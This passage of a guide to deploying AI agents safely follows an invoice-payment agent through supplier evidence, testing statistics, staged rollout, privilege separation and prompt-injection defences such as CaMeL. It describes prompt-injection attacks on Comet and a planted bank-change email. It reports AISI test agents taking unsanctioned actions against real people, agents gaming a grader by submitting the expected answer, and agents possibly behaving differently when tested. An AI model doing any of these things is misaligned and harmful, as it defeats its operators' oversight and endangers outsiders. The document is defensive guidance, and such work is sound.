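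The 30 products also do not represent all agents, because Staufer and colleagues chose prominent ones and left out specialised agents and those that companies build for internal use. The Index supports the claim that a buyer of a leading general-purpose agent will usually find no safety results to read. It does not show that 83% of deployed agents have had no internal safety test.

Unless the supplier shares its test results, a deployer has the same evidence about a tested agent as about an untested one.

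The Index is also partly out of date. It lists Claude Code as needing the user's permission to edit files and run commands, but this is no longer the default on the three plans that Anthropic moved to auto mode in August 2026.

Newer assessments of AI companies do not fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of OpenAI's broader set of evaluations. It also surveyed companies about external safety testing before deployment. But its grades apply to whole companies, which may test some products much less carefully than others.

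### Three agents compared

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent of each type in more detail. The table combines their case studies with the Index entries for the products.

| | ChatGPT Agent (chat) | Comet (browser) | HubSpot Breeze Agents (enterprise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | L2 to L4 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L3 in design; L5 with automatic triggers |
| Approval | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout | The researchers met no request for approval | On by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it |
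| Containment | A virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with limited network access from its terminal | None found | Tool permissions and user roles |
| Safety results | A system card for the agent | None found | None published |
| Outside testing | SecureBio, on biological risks | None found | A penetration test, without published results |

ChatGPT Agent is the best documented of the three. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection, bias, hallucination, cyber capabilities and help with biological weapons, among others. Outside testing is narrower. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined biological risks, and OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also tried to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute access to unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and to versions of the model with some guardrails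 removed.

Few outside testers get that much access, and the work addresses a serious danger, but it is of little help in predicting whether the agent would pay a forged invoice. The most relevant item in the entry for that is OpenAI's prompt injection testing, which used its own internal datasets. A deployer would want to know whether those datasets contain anything like a supplier's email with false bank details.

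Comet has the highest autonomy in the AI Agent Index, but Perplexity has disclosed very little about its safety. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no test results for Comet itself. Outside researchers showed that instructions hidden in a web page could act as commands to the agent, and that a crafted link could extract data from connected services. The Index's *Comet* entry also mentions a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer.

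The same entry lists compliance with SOC 2, a standard for auditing how service companies protect customer data, and with PCI, a set of rules for handling card payments. These certificates are useful evidence about Perplexity's data security, but they evidently did not guarantee that Comet would ignore a malicious web page, even though Perplexity advertises it for "wrangling inboxes" and "staying on top of finances".

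HubSpot's Breeze lets a business create agents by filling in fields in ready-made prompts. Staufer and colleagues think its focus on internal databases forms a natural sandbox that limits harm to outsiders. But the customer's own records are inside that sandbox, so the customer bears the damage if an agent corrupts them. HubSpot hired PacketLabs to run a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, but published neither the method nor the results. HubSpot's trust page for the product, *Breeze Agents*, sets out security controls under three published frameworks, including a list of the ten main risks of language-model applications. Buyers can see from the page which controls exist, but they also need to know how often those controls fail.

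*HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*, from the commercial software marketplace G2, provides some independent evidence about one Breeze product. It reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 standard tasks and scored 69% for complying with policy. The test measures performance, and its single policy score doesn't show whether departures from company policy were harmless or serious, such as promising a refund that nobody authorised.

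### Why agents reach customers untested

Staufer and colleagues did not ask developers why they disclose so little. The following explanations come from how companies build and sell agents, and the Index does not measure how much each contributes.

Developers concentrate their testing on the model. The AI Agent Index entry for ChatGPT, for example, lists evaluations of GPT-5. This is efficient because almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one set of tests can inform many products. But these tests do not establish how an agent will behave, as the study's lead author stressed to the University of Cambridge, and a company that builds an agent on a tested model may be tempted to treat the model's results as results for its agent.

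Enterprise platforms leave many safeguards to their customers. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protections. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe how to set up guardrails but document no sandbox. They tend to define safety as data security and regulatory compliance, which corporate buyers have long asked software vendors about. An agent can launch untested if the customer assumes the platform has tested it and the platform assumes the customer will.

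Even a conscientious company may be unable to test the whole system, because no one company controls it. The developer of the invoice agent's model does not know that someone will connect it to a bank. The platform that runs the scaffold cannot foresee every use. The deployer knows its own suppliers and payment rules but cannot inspect the model, and the bank controls what happens to a payment it receives. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed enterprise agent as the joint product of a platform and a business, neither of which can fully see the other's contribution.

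OpenAI is in a better position with ChatGPT Agent because it makes both the model and the scaffold and can see how people use the product. This helps explain why it could publish a system card for the agent. But controlling the model is not enough when customers choose the tools and design the workflow, as they do in OpenAI's AgentKit, where OpenAI leaves guardrails largely to them.

Finally, nobody can test a customer's particular combination of model, prompts, tools and permissions before the customer creates it. The platform's developer could test a sample invoice agent with a sample mailbox, but the customer will add its own instructions, connect its own accounting system and perhaps select a different model. Nine of the 30 products explicitly let users choose between models from several providers. A supplier's test on a typical configuration is still useful if the customer knows how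 its own configuration differs.

These explanations don't excuse the lack of published results. Although a platform can't test every configuration, it can test its default one and publish the results. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting may be insufficient and structured requirements may be needed.

### Questions for the supplier

Suppose the company asks its supplier for evidence that the invoice agent is safe, and receives the underlying model's system card, a SOC 2 report and a penetration test summary. The company still doesn't know how often the agent would pay the wrong account after reading a poisoned invoice.

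The supplier might also provide an "agent card", but people use this name for different things. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted a card that works like a nutrition label, listing an agent's tools, its autonomy level and evidence of least privilege. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, uses the name for a file in which a provider describes an agent's abilities so that other software can find the agent. Providers can sign this file cryptographically. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a signature can help to verify who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but does not establish that its claims are true or safe. Six of the 30 agents in the Index, all enterprise platforms, support Agent2Agent.

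The questions below are requests for evidence about the agent itself. They are a proposal based on the gaps in the Index, and nobody has tested whether suppliers who answer them well have safer agents.

| Question | What would count as an answer | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did you test? | The versions of the model and scaffold, the tools and permissions connected to them, and the date | A system card for the model alone |
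| How often did the agent do something harmful or unauthorised? | The number of runs and the failure rate for each kind of harm, with the share of ordinary tasks completed in the same test | A security certificate, or one average score for all harms |
| Who else tested it? | The tester's name, the risks covered, the access the supplier gave, and the report | The name of a testing firm |
| What will it do without asking once it is live? | A list of actions for our configuration, including those that start from an automatic trigger | The approval settings in the design tool |
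| What can its credentials reach? | Each permission matched to the task that needs it, and a demonstration that a forbidden action fails | An instruction telling the model what to avoid |
| How do we stop this one agent, and what will we see in the log? | A demonstration on a running agent, with a sample log | A switch that stops every agent we have |
| What happens when you change something? | A written promise to give notice before changing the model, prompts or tools, and to repeat the affected tests | Release notes after the change |
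| What has already gone wrong? | Dated incidents and vulnerabilities, what the supplier fixed, and how to report new ones | "No known incidents", with no account of how the supplier looks for them |

The second question needs separate rates because an average can hide an unacceptable failure. An agent that handles 99% of test cases safely might still fail whenever it receives an email requesting a change to a supplier's bank details. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes minimum standards that a deployment must meet whatever its overall performance. It also grades evidence by rigour and independence, so a supplier's own test counts, but less than an outside one. Under this scheme, a material change to the agent invalidates its profile. A similar rule would be useful for Breeze, where HubSpot's software selects the model automatically and the customer may not know which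 one the supplier tested.

A supplier may have good reason not to publish details of successful attacks, since criminals could copy them, but it can still show them to a customer under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses, or has no results, the company should treat the action in question as untested when it sets the agent's level of autonomy. A supplier that admits it has not tested an action is more helpful than one that offers a certificate for something else, because the company then knows where to begin its own tests.

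## Testing the agent in its own setting and widening its use in stages

If the supplier has no test results, the deployer has to produce its own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six agencies in five countries, recommends starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and adding access and autonomy in phases. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), as do Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) in the Singapore Consensus's section on agents. None of these groups measured whether organisations that follow this advice have fewer accidents. The procedure below combines their recommendations and applies them to the invoice agent.

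### Harms, tasks and copies

The company first lists the harms it wants to avoid. Its table of actions and autonomy levels is a good starting point, because each action can go wrong in its own ways. The agent might pay a forged invoice, pay a real one twice, or replace a supplier's bank details with false ones. The accounts staff should help write the list, since they know which mistakes have cost the company money before.

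Next, the company can build test tasks from real work, using several hundred past invoices and the payments its clerks made. Few of these invoices will contain an attack, so testers need to add some that do, and awkward cases such as a missing order number. IMDA recommends testing whether the agent follows the company's procedures, asks a person when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. In some tasks, the correct answer should be to do nothing or to ask a person.

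The agent then attempts these tasks on copies of the company's systems. It gets a duplicate mailbox, a duplicate supplier database and a simulated bank that records payments without moving money. The copies should return the same errors and delays as the originals. Testers should remove live passwords and tokens from the copied emails, because the agent might find one and use it.

### Testing under the real restrictions

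An agent may do better on a copy that has looser permissions than the live system. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this effect for 12 coding agents, each consisting of a model in a fixed scaffold. Four Claude models ran in Claude Code, three GPT-5.6 models in Codex, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four other models in Terminus-2. Each agent attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, three times at each of three levels of restriction:

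- At the control level, the agent had administrator rights, an open network and writable files.
- At the non-root level, it lost the administrator rights.
- At the strictest level, it could also reach only an approved list of 205 internet domains, plus its own vendor's, and could write files only in a small set of working directories.

The operating system enforced these limits, and nobody told the agents about them, so an agent discovered a limit only when an action failed. The study therefore measures how well agents work under an enforced policy. It does not show whether they would obey a written policy, or whether the enforced one would stop an attacker.

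Every agent succeeded less often and cost more at the strictest level than at the control level. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, from 82.0% to 74.9%, but its cost per task rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, from 73.4% to 55.1%, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Small differences between agents mean little with only three attempts per task.

Part of the loss came from seven tasks that the strictest policy made impossible, for example by forbidding a file location that the instructions required. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. The share of runs that stopped early hardly changed (2.4% to 2.7%), but more runs ran out of time (12.0% to 16.4%) or finished with a wrong solution (12.8% to 15.5%).

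A deployer can predict where this will happen before running the agent. Davidovich and colleagues replayed each task's reference solution under the strictest policy. On tasks where that solution still worked, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On tasks where it no longer worked but another solution existed, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The company could run a similar check by having a clerk process a sample of invoices with exactly the agent's permissions.

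The study also shows why a grader should check how the agent reached its answer. One task required an agent to download a dataset and count its tokens, but the policy blocked the download. Agents still passed 13 times by submitting the expected number, because the grader checked only the answer.

The evidence comes from a single benchmark. Davidovich and colleagues work at Accomplish AI, which funded the study. They have published their code, so others can repeat the study.

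### Isolating the test

Copies protect the company only if the agent cannot reach anything else. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

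The agents did not break out of their virtual machines. AISI had allowed them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. The result is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary business agent would misbehave.

It does show how a test can put outsiders at risk. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for these runs. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt had made the task appear impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when the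 prompt was correct.

The company testing its invoice agent should therefore block every route from the copies to the real bank and to suppliers' real email addresses. A person or program should watch the runs as they happen and be able to stop them. Testers should also confirm that each task has a legitimate solution, or that the agent can pass by asking for help. A later section explains how to build the sandbox.

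### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent completes 300 test runs without a harmful payment. If it has a probability p of failing on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

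For 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, so an agent that handles 2,000 tasks a day could still fail 20 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 1%. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 6,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one a year would take more than two million.

A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If the company wants a separate bound for each of ten kinds of harm and tests each with 30 of the 300 runs, each bound is about 10% even with no failures. If the grader misses a fifth of harmful payments, 300 runs with no detected failures give a bound of 1.25%.

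A team that changes the agent after a failure should restart its count of clean runs, using new tasks. Even then, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs. If the team tests ten versions with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### What breaks the calculation

The bound applies to live work only if the test tasks resemble it. Testing on invoices from March won't show how the agent handles the year-end rush. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that evaluations of agents can be sensitive to minor changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. The runs also have to be independent. Running the same ten invoices 30 times provides much less evidence than running 300 different ones. Runs can influence one another, as they did at AISI, where one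 agent left material online that later agents found and used.

The calculation doesn't hold for attackers, because they choose their inputs. If the agent resisted 300 copies of a known attack, the company has learned little about how it would handle a different one. Bengio and colleagues cite work by NIST, the US standards institute, which found that defences that stop known attacks can fail against new strategies. Attackers can also keep trying, and an attack that works 1% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Testers therefore need to adapt their attacks to the agent's defences and repeat the tests as new methods appear.

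The live agent may also run on a different model from the one the company tested. Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers, and by default Anthropic passes the requests they flag to Claude Opus 4.8. In the runs by Davidovich and colleagues, Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests sent to Fable 5, and in 12.9% of runs it answered all of them. Even with the same model, an agent can drift from its tested behaviour as it accumulates memories, such as three months of notes about suppliers.

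A model may recognise that it is being tested. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may change their behaviour under evaluation, and Bengio and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when models can detect them. Neither reports how often this happens. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, its failure rate will be lower in tests than in service, and more test runs will not reveal the difference.

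An agent that mistakes a live system for a test is also dangerous, because it may be less careful. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. Realistic copies make a test harder to recognise. A mailbox containing six messages, all from "Test Supplier Ltd", is obviously a test. The company should also compare the agent's behaviour on the copies with its behaviour on live work. A large difference means that the test was a poor guide to live behaviour, whatever the cause.

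### From proposals to a small share of the work

In the next stage the agent sees live work but still can't act on it. It reads the day's invoices and proposes payments, while the clerks do their jobs as usual without seeing the proposals. The company then compares the agent's proposals with the clerks' payments, which can reveal mistakes that testers did not think of. Someone needs to examine each disagreement, because the clerk may be wrong.

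This stage has two weaknesses. First, the agent now reads real emails, including real attacks, so it should have read-only access and no way to send anything out. Second, nobody carries out the agent's proposals, so it never has to respond to their results. The company has to simulate the bank's replies or accept that it has tested only the first step of a longer task.

The company can then let the agent act on a small share of the work. IMDA suggests limiting a rollout by users, tools and systems, for example by starting with trained users and lower-risk internal systems. The invoice agent might begin with 5% of small invoices from known suppliers, with a clerk approving every payment. The company should choose these invoices at random from those that qualify, because if staff send the agent only the easy ones, its results will be better than they would be across all qualifying invoices.

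The 3/n rule also shows how long a stage would have to last. An agent with 5% of 2,000 daily tasks handles 100 a day, so 30 days without a failure give 3,000 tasks and a bound of 0.1%. But at the same 5%, a company that makes 1,000 payments a month would give its agent only 50 and would need five years to reach that bound. A small company can't get strong statistical evidence this way, so it must rely more on tests with copies and on limits on the size of each payment.

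If the results meet criteria the company set beforehand, the company can widen the agent's use. It should change one thing at a time, such as the share of work, the size of payments or the need for approval. Otherwise, if failures rise, it won't know which change caused the rise.

An agent gains autonomy only for the kinds of actions in its record. Three thousand payments to known suppliers without errors provide little evidence about how it will handle payments to new accounts. Approved payments also don't show what the agent would do without review unless the company counts the proposals that clerks rejected. An agent can also lose autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services scheme in which a system automatically reduces its autonomy after a security event.

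The Australian Cyber Security Centre is stricter about widening an agent's use, and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would probably let the invoice agent save drafts but never release a payment.

### What to log and when to halt

The log should allow someone to reconstruct what the agent did and why. It should include each input, tool call, argument and result, any change to the agent's memory or permissions, and the model that answered each request. The agent should have no write access to the log. Logs need their own protection because they may contain bank details and customers' messages.

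Incomplete logs can hide problems. Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for only 6,194 of their 9,612 runs, because long transcripts exceeded the storage limit. Reviewers can confirm from a shortened record that the system blocked an action, but not that it blocked none. For agents that produce too much data to review, IMDA advises prioritizing high-risk activities such as database updates and financial transactions.

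Before the release begins, while nobody is under pressure to continue, the company should decide what will halt it. The thresholds below are a proposal for the invoice agent, based partly on the alerts that IMDA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommend.

| What the log shows | Response |
|---|---|
| A payment to an account that is not on file, or an attempt to use someone else's login | Stop the agent and withdraw its bank token |
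| Many blocked actions, or the same tool call over and over | Pause the agent until a person has read the log |
| A difference between the payments the agent reports and the bank's record | Pause the agent and check every payment since the records last matched |
| A new model, prompt or tool | Return to proposals only, and repeat the affected tests |
| More corrections by clerks than in the previous stage | Keep the current share of work and investigate before widening |

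### Stopping and rolling back

A message telling the agent to stop works only if the model follows it. Bengio and colleagues recommend stop mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. The company could shut down the scaffold or ask the bank to cancel the agent's token. The company should also be able to slow the agent down or pause it, because ending a task abruptly can itself cause damage. If the agent stops after paying three of six invoices, someone needs to know which three, or the company may pay them twice.

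Rolling back the agent means restoring an earlier version of its model, prompts and tools. The company also needs a saved copy of the agent's memory from before the problem, because a restored agent that still has a false bank account in its notes will repeat the mistake. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the company may have to return the work to its clerks.

None of this reverses what the agent has already done. Bengio and colleagues report that Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that someone can undo them as a unit. That works for database entries and drafts, but often not for payments. The company should practise the whole procedure on the copies and time it from the first bad action, not the first alert, because the two were about three days apart at AISI.

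### Learning from use

Some people argue, with good reason, that an organisation can learn about certain risks only by using the agent. IMDA accepts that testers can't cover every outcome before deployment, because agents act autonomously in environments that change. For example, a test copy of a mailbox won't include fraudulent emails that arrive the following month, and staff may use the agent in ways that its testers never considered.

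The argument supports putting an agent to work before every question has an answer, but not giving it all the work at once. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of its tasks. If it handled all 2,000 tasks a day, it would fail about 60 times in three days. If it handled 5% of them, it would fail about three times in those three days, with a 95% chance of at least one failure. The company would learn about the problem almost as quickly, with a twentieth as many failures.

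This works only if someone notices the failures and the harm is tolerable. The harm may also fall on people who never agreed to the experiment, such as a supplier whose money goes to a criminal. Bengio and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires participants' consent and a plan for withdrawal in tests of high-risk systems.

Staged release is much less useful against rare disasters. If an agent does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks, a month at 100 tasks a day has only about a 3% chance of revealing it. At full volume, it would happen about once every 50 days. The company can't wait for such a failure to show up in use, so it has to limit in advance what the agent's credentials allow it to do.

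## Separating the agent's privileges

Limits on an agent's credentials work even if no one has tested the agent, because they do not depend on how the model behaves. The ideas behind them come from research on shared operating systems that long predates language models.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed eight principles for protecting computer systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One is least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or an attack, and it leaves fewer programs and users to investigate when someone misuses a privilege.

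With agents, the principle has to cover the arguments of a tool call as well as the tool's name. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a landlord's notice and updates the user's standing order for the rent. An attacker has planted instructions in the notice to redirect a different standing order to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a permission to "update standing orders" allows both.

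Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed separation of privilege, the principle that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. Different people can hold the keys, so no single accident or deception opens the lock. A company applies this when its invoice agent prepares a payment and a clerk releases it with a separate bank login. Engineers now use the similar phrase "privilege separation" mainly for a different idea, dividing a system so that the part exposed to untrusted input does not hold the dangerous rights.

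### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics, but the directory also held customers' billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

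The compiler was a deputy for two parties, with its own authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write output, and it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and had no token for the billing file.

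An invoice agent that reads suppliers' emails while holding the company's bank token is in the same position as the compiler. A criminal cannot make a payment from the company's account, but can send an email asking for one. If the agent complies, the bank receives a valid request from an authorised customer. The agent is easier to confuse than the compiler because the clerk's request and the criminal's email both reach the model as text, whereas the compiler received the user's file name in a separate field.

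The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar scenario in its joint guide. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's rights to modify contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this activity looks like a trusted agent doing its job, which delays detection.

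### The OpenSSH precedent

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman showed how to divide a program to limit the damage an attacker can do by exploiting a bug. They worked on OpenSSH, software for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server needed full administrator rights to check passwords, use the computer's secret key and switch to the account of whoever was logging in. The same process read messages from strangers, so an attacker who found a bug in the code that read them could take over the whole computer.

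Provos and colleagues split the server into two processes. An unprivileged process handles network communication, under an account that has almost no rights and can access only an empty directory. A much smaller process, the monitor, keeps the administrator rights and answers a short list of requests, such as whether a password is correct. It accepts each request only at the appropriate stage of the login. Once the user has logged in, the network process gets only that user's rights.

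An attacker who takes over the network process can still send requests to the monitor, but can't make it do anything outside the list. Provos and colleagues reported that the split would have limited the damage from vulnerabilities in earlier versions, including some discovered after they implemented it.

The design is harder to copy for an agent. OpenSSH's monitor can determine whether a password is correct by checking it against a stored record. But a request to pay €4,200 to a particular account may be legitimate or fraudulent, and the request alone doesn't show which. A monitor for the invoice agent would need information about where the account number came from.

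### Credentials, copies and sandboxes

A deployer can limit the damage without solving that problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released the joint guide on 1 May 2026 with the National Security Agency, the Australian centre and three other agencies. On privileges, the guide asks organisations to:

- give each agent its own identity and keys, keep a registry of approved agents, and refuse access to any agent that is not in it
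- limit each agent to the resources, operations and times that its task needs
- replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them
- check permission at every request instead of once at start-up
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges, or from delegating tasks without approval and an expiry date.

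The start-up check matters because permissions can go out of date while an agent is running. In another of the guide's scenarios, a customer support agent relies on stored authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised its scheduling component. The attacker can then use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, addresses this by requiring a system to check every access to every object.

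The table sets out the main practical measures for a company that runs several agents.

| Measure | Harm it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Agents share a login, so nobody can tell which one made a payment or shut out only that one | More accounts to create, review and close |
| Narrow credentials that expire | A thief copies a token and uses it for weeks, or for other tasks | A service to issue the tokens, and tasks that fail when a token expires midway |
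| Different credentials for reading and writing | A planted instruction turns a search into a change | A handover whenever a task needs both |
| Different credentials for test and production | An agent mistakes a live database for a copy and deletes it | A second environment to keep up to date |
| Backups that the agent's credentials cannot change | The company loses its records permanently | Storage, and regular practice at restoring them |
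| A sandbox for files and network access | An agent reads unrelated files, or sends data to an attacker's server | Legitimate work that the sandbox also blocks |

A separate identity helps only if the company also checks who is asking. Suppose any employee can send requests to the invoice agent, and the agent can read the whole payroll. An employee who is not allowed to see colleagues' salaries can ask the agent for them, which makes the agent a confused deputy without any prompt injection. The company can prevent this by having its payroll system check the rights of both the agent and the employee who made the request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person using it.

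Read-only access prevents changes but not disclosure. An agent that can read customer records and open web pages can leak the records by including them in a web address. A sandbox therefore has to restrict both file and network access, because an agent with open network access can send out whatever it is allowed to read, and one with open file access can damage files outside its task. Even a short list of approved sites can leave a gap if one of them accepts uploads from anyone, since an attacker can open an account there and tell the agent to upload the data to it.

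Backups can restore a deleted supplier database, but they can't recover a payment or make a leaked document secret again. They also fail if the agent's credentials can delete them along with the original, so the company should keep them under an account that no agent can use.

The loss of legitimate work is the best-measured drawback because Davidovich and colleagues tested for it, as described earlier. A company under pressure to get results may loosen the sandbox, so it helps to find out in advance which tasks need an exception.

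### Written rules and enforced limits

Many organisations write their security rules in a file that the agent reads, such as CLAUDE.md, which holds Claude Code's instructions for a project. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, divides an agent's controls into four layers: instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation. The instructions are only advice, while software enforces the other three. Soldani considers confusion between these layers the most common cause of loss of control, though this is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measured finding.

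Enforceable and unenforceable rules are easy to confuse because they look the same on the page. Claude Code has a built-in control that can enforce "Never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases a software package. It has no matching control for "Never put customer secrets in logs", because someone or something has to judge what counts as a secret. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, looked for built-in controls that matched the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A language model identified 870 such rules, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a built-in control that could enforce them without extra code, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule.

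A team may still be able to enforce the other rules by adding its own checks, such as a scanner that looks for passwords before anyone publishes code. Yan measured only whether a matching control existed, not whether the team had switched it on. The files came from a search ranked by relevance, and the method for finding rules caught about two thirds of those that a person found, so the percentages may not hold for all projects.

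People can also misunderstand enforced controls. In Claude Code, a list of allowed internet domains does not block other domains unless the developer also turns on a strict setting or a managed lockdown. Yan discovered this when rechecking the study's reference table against the documentation. A deployer should therefore test a limit by having the agent's account attempt something forbidden and confirming that the attempt fails.

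*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tried to compare a written rules file with an enforced gate. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on small projects that gave them a reason to break a rule. In one project, the approved route to a service denied access, and the documentation mentioned an old route marked "do not use". In another, the agent's credential had expired, but a file contained a more powerful one. A third contained a planted instruction to post the agent's token to a telemetry address on a simulated service, and a fourth recommended an invented software package. The vendors' permission prompts were off.

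Each agent worked with no rules file, with a rules file that covered the temptation, or with a neutral text of similar length. For the first three temptations, the gate was a filter that used no model. It compared each request with a fixed list of forbidden requests, blocked any match and recorded the attempt.

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs (3 of the 45 without the rules file and 2 of the 45 with it). All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked all 11 of their forbidden requests. With the neutral text and no gate, requests of the same kinds reached the simulated service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service rejected them in three of those seven.

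The study can't show whether the rules file worked. A scripting error applied the gate to every run with the rules file and every run without any file, so there was no record of what those agents would have done unblocked. Each condition also had only 15 runs per temptation, fewer than the 20 that Dhuri had required in advance. The formal result for all four temptations was therefore "no verdict". The same person also designed and scored the study. The results do support the narrower finding that the gate stopped the requests on its list, but this kind of gate offers no protection against dangers that nobody thought to list.

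The rules file may even have helped. Without a file, OpenCode got the more powerful credential through to the service in all five runs. In the five runs with the rules file, it tried to use such a credential only once, and the gate blocked it. Five runs are too few to establish this, but a written rule takes little effort and may reduce the number of attempts that a gate has to stop.

The same file had an unexpected effect on ordinary programming tasks. It included a rule requiring agents to protect repeatable operations, such as payments, from running twice. Codex CLI applied the rule to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's interpretation of the rule was defensible. If a company changes its model,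 the new one may therefore interpret an old rule differently, whereas a limit enforced by the bank stays the same.

The study's test software accidentally left secret keys for four AI services in every agent's environment, and one agent printed all of them when it listed its settings. No agent used another company's key.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Enforced limits on credentials are not enough for the invoice agent, because its job requires it to read emails from strangers and to pay people. If the same model does both, a forged email can influence a payment that the credentials allow. Several designs address this by separating the model that reads untrusted text from the one that chooses actions, much as OpenSSH separated its network process from its monitor.

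Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, proposed a two-model pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

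Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it under a label, such as `$VAR1`. It then sends a command to summarize `$VAR1`. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to display `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model has handled only the labels, so an instruction inside the email can't make it call a tool.

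The email can still change what the labels contain. If the privileged model plans to "pay the account number in `$VAR2`", an attacker can supply a false account number without changing the plan. Willison also warned that the pattern makes assistants harder to build and less convenient, and that a false summary can still deceive the person who reads it.

### One email through CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues addressed the false account number with a system called CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL keeps the separation between a trusted planner and a quarantined reader, and adds an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from.

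Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay the latest invoice from Northgate Paper. The email with the invoice contains a planted instruction, which says that Northgate has changed banks, gives a criminal's account number and tells the agent to forward the last 50 emails to an outside address. The planner might write a program like this simplified one:

```
email = latest_email(sender="billing@northgate.example")
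invoice = read_fields(email, ["order_number", "amount"])
supplier = find_supplier("Northgate Paper")
pay(account=supplier.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```
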